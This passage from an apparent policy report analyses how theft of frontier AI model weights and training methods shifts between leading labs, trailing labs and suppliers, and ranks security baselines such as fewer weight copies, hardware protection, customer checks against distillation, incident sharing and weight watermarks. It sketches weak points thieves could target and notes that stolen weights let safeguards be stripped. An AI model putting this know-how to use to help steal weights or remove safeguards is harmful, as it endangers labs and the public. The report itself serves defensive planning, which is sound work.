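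The table shows the share of the loss that hardening prevents if it stops all thefts from the leader and every attempt costs the same. In the "easier" columns, the chances of success are 30% and 40%.

| Trailing lab's distance behind the leader | State 12 months behind, labs equally secure | State 12 months behind, trailing lab easier | State 6 months behind, labs equally secure | State 6 months behind, trailing lab easier |
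|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 months | 50% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 months | 75% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

If the trailing lab is one month behind the leading lab and easier to steal from, the state would target the trailing lab from the start. Even heavy spending on security at the leading lab would then save nothing, because it would not change the state's choice.

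Hardening the leading lab helps most against a state close behind it, which has little to gain from any other lab, and least against a state far behind. In November 2026, when Google was three weeks behind Anthropic, hardening Anthropic alone would have prevented about 6% of the loss to a state 12 months behind, even if the two labs were equally secure. In June, when Google was six months behind OpenAI, hardening both OpenAI and Anthropic would have prevented half the loss to such a state.

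These figures give every month of progress equal value. If AI models begin to do most of the work of improving AI, the latest few months could be worth more than all the earlier ones, and the table would understate the benefit of protecting the leader.

### Races between states and misuse by criminals

In a race between states, the main benefit of stealing a model is the months of development it saves. The gap between the United States and China looks small on some measures. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 in 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). On that kind of scale, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, China would gain little by stealing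 from any American lab except the leading ones.

Thiergart argues that leading labs would need strong security even if China caught up, because each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. Knowing a lab's methods could help a saboteur choose what to attack. A saboteur who wants to stop the leader can't do so by attacking a trailing lab.

Misuse is different because a criminal needs a model good enough for his crime, not necessarily the best one. Suppose the leader's model reaches a dangerous level of skill in January, a second lab's model in March and an open-weight model in July. If every lab is easy to steal from, a criminal can have a dangerous model in January. Securing only the leader delays him until March, and securing both labs delays him until July. After that he can download one, so better security at either lab no longer affects this danger.

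The delay is useful only if defenders use it. AISI describes the open-weight gap as time for them to prepare. If hospitals and software firms need five months to repair the flaws that such a model could find, a two-month delay leaves them exposed for three months, while a six-month delay gives them enough time to finish. A critic of open release, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, notes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

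A two-month lag only modestly reduces what the stolen model can do. Lyptus Research measures hacking skill by how long a task would take a human expert. It found that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. At that rate, a model two months behind the leader can complete tasks about four fifths as long as those the leader can, which is easily enough for most criminals.

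Open models are already good enough for some attacks. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Better security at every closed lab would not prevent an attacker from doing the same.

### When a free model is good enough

Free open-weight models reduce what a thief gains by stealing a closed one, because he gains only the closed model's extra value. In the earlier example, the leader's secrets were worth 100 to the thief and the trailing lab's 60. Suppose an open-weight model now gives him 40 of that value for free. The leader's secrets are then worth an extra 60, and attacking the leader has a payoff of 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8. The trailing lab's are worth an extra 20, and attacking it has a payoff of 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2. If the leader hardens its security, this thief won't switch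 to the trailing lab, but he would still gain from attacking the contractor that holds the leader's secrets, with a payoff of 0.25 × 60 − 10 = 5. Open weights therefore discourage thieves from switching to another lab more than they discourage them from seeking another route to the leader's secrets.

Some labs' models may hardly be worth stealing. In June 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 on Epoch's index and the free GLM-5.2 scored 153. The margins of error overlap, so GLM-5.2 may not have been better, but anyone who stole Grok would have taken a considerable risk for little or no gain in general ability.

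Free models are also often cheaper to run. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated cyberattack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. These prices include profit. A thief wouldn't pay the lab's price for a stolen model, but would need to find enough chips to run it. A gang with a few rented servers may get more from a free model than from a stolen one it can barely run.

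Open weights don't always limit a closed model's value. A specialised model may be far ahead in one skill, as Mythos Preview was in hacking, even if open models are close behind in general ability. A thief who wants that skill can't get it from an open model.

A closed model can also be worth stealing because a thief who has the weights can remove its safeguards. Claude Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's test, so a criminal with an ordinary account might get little help from it. But AISI found that the weak safeguards on open models barely hindered its tests, so an unrestricted closed model is worth stealing only if it can do something open models can't.

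Index scores also don't measure what a lab knows about training. A company with a mediocre model may have found a cheap method that would improve everybody's models, and publishing its weights wouldn't reveal the method. A planned release also reduces what a thief gains by stealing a model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points more than any released open-weight model, but someone who stole its weights before Moonshot publishes them would gain only a few weeks or months of early access.

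### Which labs to protect first

The case for protecting the leading lab first is that it has the most to lose. Its newest models and methods exist nowhere else, and a thief who published its weights would give everyone the same capability at once. A trailing lab's models are less valuable, and free models reduce their value further. General Motors protected its most-stolen cars first, and thefts of those cars fell sharply with no measured rise in thefts of similar American cars. Spies also seem interested in the leaders. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested a man accused of spying on OpenAI. Security experts are scarce, so sending them to a lab whose models are worse than free ones would waste their time.

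One argument for securing the trailing labs first is that a near-equal model is almost as useful to a thief and may be much easier to steal. The title of FAR.AI's announcement describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model", which is nearly right for misuse if the weakest model is dangerous enough. Improving a poorly protected lab is also likely to be cheaper, since moving from SL2 to SL3 takes ordinary good practice, while nobody yet knows how to reach SL5. In the earlier example with one thief and three targets, almost all of the benefit came when the last lab improved.

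The lead changes hands quickly, which is another reason to protect several labs. Thiergart's task force wanted to make SL5 possible within three years, but no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, and some have led for only a few weeks. A lab that starts a major security programme when it takes the lead will probably lose the lead long before it finishes the programme. Protecting only the leader in September 2026 would have left out Google, which led the index by the end of October.

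On the late-2026 figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close that it makes little sense to single out one as the leader. Securing only one of them would set a thief back only a few weeks. After these three, the next priority should be other labs whose models are clearly better than open models, especially if misuse is the main worry. Labs below that level can come later unless they hold specialised models or valuable training methods. If one lab's private models turned out to be six months or more ahead of everyone else's, protecting that lab first would be the better choice in a race between states. But it would still delay criminals only until a less secure lab built a model good enough for them.

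## Which security baselines would limit displacement

A security baseline is a minimum set of protections that every organisation in a defined group must have. How well it limits displacement depends as much on who is in the group as on how strict the baseline is. If the group includes only one of the three leading labs, thieves still have two good substitutes. If it includes all three but none of their suppliers, thieves can reach the same secrets more easily through a supplier.

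### Who has to protect what

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but which companies can use to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must name the kinds of attacker its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the company judges whether to expect attacks from intelligence services. It must keep a register of every device and location that stores its unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access them. It can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose.

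These duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes economic sense, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free model. If regulators judged capability by Artificial Analysis' index, the exemption would now cover closed models that score below 32, and below 46 once Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the code doesn't explain how to compare a model that is worse in general with one that is worse only at hacking.

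Three American states have passed laws that rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 applies its security provisions to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act requires an identical framework from January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

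Illinois's SB 315 covers the same companies as the other two laws and adds an annual independent audit, which neither of them requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its framework and audit duties start in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will operate in those states anyway.

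The three laws are loose security standards because none sets a level of protection that a company has to reach. A lab could comply by publishing a modest security plan and following it, and the Illinois auditor would mainly check that it had done so. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

The UK government's voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* has a wider reach and sets out basic principles for organisations that develop or deploy AI. ISC2, an association of security professionals, reports in *UK Software Security AI Codes of Practice* (2025) that the code has 13 principles, including securing the supply chain, and also applies to system operators and data custodians.

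In the table, "through the lab" means that the rule binds the lab, which must then control who can get at its secrets elsewhere.

| Rule | Leading labs | Trailing labs | Cloud hosts | Evaluators | Contractors | Chip firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, unless a downloadable model is better | Through the lab | Through the lab | Through the lab | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only above the size limits | No | No | No | No |
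| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Only above the size limits | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Yes | Only above the size limits | No | Auditors, through the lab | No | No |
| US federal framework of June 2026 (voluntary) | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| UK code (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Probably, as system operators | Unclear | Probably, as data custodians | Unclear |

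The state laws cover Google's own models but not the models it stores for Anthropic. The EU and state rules also concentrate on weights and have no specific protections for algorithmic secrets.

The rules also differ on what a lab must report after a theft. EU signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights. In the three states, a company must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. New York's original bill also covered any theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, but legislators later narrowed it, according to the texts published by the New York State Senate. An intelligence service could therefore copy a lab's best model without the lab having to tell any of these states.

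### What labs say about acting alone

Google has argued for years that one lab's security does little good unless others match it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called this a collective action problem. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, states that some protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That was the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* in July. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 also said that the company's own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the same passage in version 3.1 omits that condition.

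Google's claim is nearly right for Google today, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have public models that score higher than Google's. A thief who gave up on Google but could break into either company could steal a better model there. The claim is too strong for a lab that leads by six months or more.

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company does itself from what it asks of the industry. This distinction is sensible, but a lab can use it to justify waiting for others to act. Labs also mostly judge their own compliance. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a stricter security standard in the latest version but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability.

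### Fewer copies and fewer people

A lab can start by keeping its secrets in fewer places, without waiting for its rivals. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, even at SL2. Other protections depend on this because a lab can't guard copies it has lost track of.

Suppose five organisations each hold a copy of a lab's weights, and each has a 4% chance of having them stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18%. Halving the risk at one of the five lowers that chance only to about 17%, while deleting two of the copies lowers it to about 12%. Deletion also prevents displacement to those two holders, provided the lab doesn't give the remaining three more access to make up for it.

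The main drawback is inconvenience. A company that serves customers around the world needs copies of the weights in several data centres. Limiting how many staff have access is harder than limiting copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which more researchers can use a model, but only through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

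This works less well for training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge of these methods among separate teams, so that fewer people know a complete method. They expect their first two security levels to impose little burden and the third to be achievable in a fairly ordinary company. The fourth and fifth may require limits on researchers' travel and conversations, which could drive away the people who develop the methods.

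### Protection that follows the secret

Some outside companies need copies of a lab's secrets, or access to them, no matter what the lab does. A baseline for these companies could depend on which secrets they hold rather than on the type of company. A cloud host or evaluator with a lab's weights would then have to protect them as well as the lab does, while a contractor that sees only harmless examples would need much less security. RAND's rule on matching supplier security extends even to companies that maintain the air conditioning.

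American defence contractors already work under a rule of this kind. They must apply NIST SP 800-171, a set of protections for sensitive government information held by private companies, and require the same protections from subcontractors that handle the information. RAND's SL3 benchmark also uses this standard. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not apply the protections consistently, and the Pentagon has since moved towards outside certification. An AI lab that only adds a security clause to its contracts should expect similar lapses.

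A small contractor may also be unable to afford the standard. A standard that cost $2 million a year to meet would take 20% of the revenue of a firm with $10 million in sales. The lab could pay part of that, or let the contractor work on the lab's machines without keeping anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows something similar for auditors, whom a lab can require to read sensitive material on its premises and bar from copying or removing it.

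Regulators need protection too. The EU's AI Office receives reports from several labs, usually without redactions. The reports describe the labs' security measures and can include summaries of new model designs that make training much more efficient. A spy who broke in could learn about several labs at once, so a rule meant to improve security could create another target. Chinese hackers have already stolen millions of security-clearance applications from another government agency, the US Office of Personnel Management.

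### A minimum set by capability

A government could limit displacement by requiring the same security for every model above a certain level of capability, whichever company made it. If only the leader's secrets are protected, even at every organisation that holds them, a thief can still settle for another lab's model. In Italy, robberies displaced by bank guards moved only to banks without guards, which suggests that equal protection can make the next target less attractive. Car theft fell after half of vehicles had immobilisers, but that is a poor guide to how many labs to cover, because a thief may need only one model nearly as capable as the leader's.

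The state laws use computing power as a rough measure of capability, which will work less well as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after 16 months a lab could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using only a quarter as many. The lab would fall below the states' threshold even though its model was equally dangerous.

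The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has the opposite problem. The chairs who led the drafting of the security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest thresholds that also account for capability. Such thresholds need reliable tests and outside checks, because a lab could avoid an expensive duty by testing its own models badly.

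A capability rule also has to take effect early. Suppose a trailing lab reaches a dangerous level two months after the leader, and improving its security takes a year. If the lab starts that work when its own model reaches the dangerous level, the model is exposed for 12 months. Even if it starts when the leader reaches that level, the model is exposed for 10. The EU code already calls for companies to estimate when they will reach their next level of risk, and a security rule could use those estimates as its trigger.

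Small firms will object that such a rule favours large competitors. California dealt with this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its security provisions, but a well-funded start-up can have an excellent model before it has much revenue. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU code lets small companies write less detailed reports but does not generally exempt them from its security requirements. The EU's compromise is better because a stolen model is equally useful whatever its maker's revenue.

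Small labs could meet the standard for less money by renting secure servers from a cloud host that already meets it. This would protect them from many ordinary attackers but put several labs' weights in one place, where a single break-in could do more damage. Governments could also pay for security tools that any lab can use, which would leave governments with less reason to exempt small developers.

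Labs outside the rules are a more serious gap. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and the EU's rules apply to models on its market. A closed lab elsewhere could become the easiest substitute target. The harm would depend on how good its models are. If the best uncovered lab is nine months behind the leader and equally secure, the baseline can still prevent up to three quarters of the loss to a state 12 months behind. If foreign labs catch up, domestic rules will achieve much less without an international agreement.

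### Locks in the hardware

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing, which protects weights even while a model runs, was the right next step, although it wasn't yet ready for production. RAND's benchmarks first include it at SL4. More than 20 specialists who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* later ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for the field. They ranked a "secure weight module" eighth. This would be a tamper-resistant device built to keep a model's weights inside it, much as banks use special hardware to protect encryption keys.

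In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard for weights that leave the lab, for example when a customer runs a model in its own data centre. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the customer's machine must pass attestation before it gets the key, as at a cloud host, and that the lab can withdraw access if conditions change. A baseline that applies wherever the weights are held needs these controls, because they let the lab check the protection instead of relying on a contract.

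The standard doesn't yet provide strong evidence that the protection works. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public test suite uses artificial evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Its 91 tests show that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show that a particular machine is safe. The system also can't distinguish a genuine signing key from one an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

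Shared hardware also means that thieves who find one flaw could attack every lab that uses the same chips. In the earlier example, suppose better hardware cuts the yearly risk at each of the five holders from 4% to 1%, but adds a 3% chance that someone finds a flaw affecting them all. The total risk would still fall from about 18% to 8%. But chip firms, which none of the binding rules cover, would become much more important to the security of weights.

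A simpler form of hardware protection limits how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Neither kind of hardware protection secures training methods that people remember or stops someone from copying a model by training another model on its answers.

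### Checks on customers

Distillers and thieves who use stolen accounts need access to a model, so labs could check who their customers are. Cloud hosts, aggregators and resellers would have to do the same, because a distiller can switch to whichever seller checks least. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but a rule against distillation would also have to cover companies that sell model access.

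Identity checks alone would not cost a distiller much. If each false identity costs $10, a network of 25,000 accounts costs $250,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. Usage limits would not help much either. RAND includes a cap on queries from the same credentials in its SL3 benchmark, but a cap low enough to stop the accounts linked to Alibaba would also stop many ordinary programmers.

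Checks are more useful when sellers can link accounts that share payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions. Sellers could then reserve the strictest checks for accounts that look connected, instead of demanding identity documents from every customer. A reseller that mixes many customers' requests would have to pass on enough information for the lab to tell those customers apart, or lose access. Some innocent customers would lose access or privacy, so they would need a way to appeal.

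### Sharing reports, and the antitrust objection

Attackers often use the same method against several companies, and a prompt warning from one can make the method useless against the rest. Suppose a gang tries a method on ten firms, one a week, with a 30% chance of success each time. The expected number of thefts is three, but it falls to 0.9 if the third firm notices the attack and warns the others before the fourth attempt. The warning has to reach suppliers as well as labs, or the gang can move to firms that didn't get it.

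*AI Security Priorities* ranks incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This ranking deserves some weight, although it is only expert opinion. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI labs. That is good reason to be cautious about the paper's recommendations on audits and testing, but Irregular has less to gain from incident sharing.

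Useful reports would include failed attempts and suspected weight thefts, even when nobody is hurt. They would record how the intruder got in, whether the same group had attacked other firms and when the victim had last improved its defences. With these details, researchers could start to measure displacement. Reports should reach other companies without teaching new attacks or identifying the victim, because a company that expects public embarrassment will be slow to report.

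Labs sometimes worry that cooperation breaks antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate prices or jointly refuse certain customers. Sharing technical warnings is fairly safe. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. A common blacklist of customers is riskier, but labs can reduce the risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide whom to serve. If labs want a binding minimum standard, a government can set it, so they don't have to agree among themselves to slow down or spend more.

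### Marks that trace a stolen copy

A lab can also hide a mark in a model's weights by slightly changing some of the numbers in a pattern it can later recognise. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of protecting weights and finds this one the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust. The mark doesn't prevent theft, but it can help investigators trace the source of a leaked copy.

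If a lab put a different mark in each holder's copy of the weights, it could tell whether a leak came from its cloud host or its evaluator. Holders would then have a stronger reason to protect the weights, since they could no longer blame one another. Hidden marks might also deter theft of unmarked models, much as hidden LoJack trackers protected cars that had none.

But a lab has to examine the stolen weights to find the mark. It might get the chance if a thief published them or sold them widely, whereas an intelligence service could run the model in secret for years. Marks would therefore do little against the thieves who worry governments most, and they aren't a substitute for preventing theft.

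### Can any baseline stop a determined state?

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, takes seriously the view that no affordable security can keep AI models from the most capable states. A state can try many routes and needs to succeed only once. Strict security also slows research, and a company only a few months ahead of its competitors has little time to lose. Some of RAND's experts thought its SL3 benchmark could stop every kind of attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

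Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, replies that labs don't have to protect everything. He expects protecting most algorithmic secrets to be too expensive, and would concentrate on the weights of the most important models. The weights are large, and most of a model's users never need direct access to them. He imagines data centres where several people must approve any transfer of weights and the cables carry only approved types of data. The aim is to make stealing a model more expensive than building an equivalent one.

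His examples are good evidence that something in constant use can still be strongly protected. Companies protect the private keys behind secure internet connections while billions of people rely on them, and governments have kept nuclear weapons both guarded and ready for use. The comparison with large models is imperfect, because a cryptographic key is tiny and fits inside simple, specialised hardware, whereas a large model needs thousands of complicated chips.

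Making theft unprofitable is also harder than Brundage suggests. He notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around $1 billion. If stealing a model cost that much and building an equivalent cost $2 billion, theft would pay only if its chance of success were above 50%. But a state that can't buy enough advanced chips may be unable to build an equivalent at any price, which would make the stolen model worth more to it than the cost of training one. It might also value the time saved more than the money.

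Giving up on protecting most algorithmic secrets also has a drawback, because a state with plenty of chips might respond to better-protected weights by stealing training methods instead. Brundage argues that methods matter only to those with the computing power to use them, and that having the best weights matters most in the end. This argument is more convincing for a state short of chips than for one that can train its own large models.

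A baseline can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop state attackers. SL3 security at every company that holds valuable secrets would block many criminals and insiders, and make some state operations slower and easier to detect. Labs could reserve the more expensive protections for the few models whose theft would be most harmful. Brundage also wants governments to share the cost, for example by funding confidential computing and publishing secure designs that less wealthy developers could copy.

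Governments could also try to deter thieves directly. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national deterrence strategy first in importance. A credible threat to punish theft from any AI company would make them all riskier targets, so it would displace less theft than securing a single lab would. But if the threat covered only the leading labs, spies could still turn to those labs' suppliers. Deterrence would also be weak against thieves who expect never to be caught or identified.

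### Ranking the baselines

The ranking below is for a government or lab that mainly wants to prevent the theft of weights and training methods. It is based on how much loss from displaced theft each measure could prevent, what the measure costs, and how strong the evidence is that it works.

| Rank | Baseline | What it blocks | Who must take part | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer copies and less outside access | Routes through unnecessary holders | Each lab, without waiting for others | Slower work and less flexibility | Strong logic and broad agreement on copies, but not on staff numbers |
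| 2 | Protection that follows the secret | Routes through the remaining holders | Hosts, evaluators, contractors and regulators | Audits and help for small suppliers | Several breaches show the need, but no study measures the benefit |
| 3 | A minimum set by capability | Moves to a less secure rival | Every lab with a sufficiently capable model | High for small labs | Economic models and evidence from banks and cars |
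| 4 | Shared incident reports | Repeated use of the same method | Labs and their suppliers | Low, if reports stay confidential | Expert opinion |
| 5 | Hardware-protected weights | Copying by hosts and intruders | Chip firms, hosts and labs | New equipment and development | Strong expert support, but little proof at full scale |
| 6 | Customer checks | Distillation and some stolen accounts | Every seller of model access | Less privacy and some wrongly blocked customers | Clear need, but distillers adapt quickly |
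| 7 | Hidden marks | Open use or resale of stolen weights | Labs | Low | Promising experiments, but little use against secret theft |

The case for ranking the first two measures highest is fairly strong, because they close routes to the leader's own secrets and labs can start on both without new laws. The capability-based minimum comes third because it needs legislation and reliable tests, and its value depends on how close rivals are to the leader. With three labs as close as they were in late 2026, it could easily be more useful than further protection at any one of them.

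The order of the other four is less certain, since no trial has compared them. Hardware protection would rank first for protecting weights if independent tests showed it worked on the largest models at a reasonable cost. Customer checks would come first for a lab mainly worried about imitation by competitors. Incident reports may be worth starting early whatever their rank, because they are cheap and could reveal which of the other measures thieves are evading.
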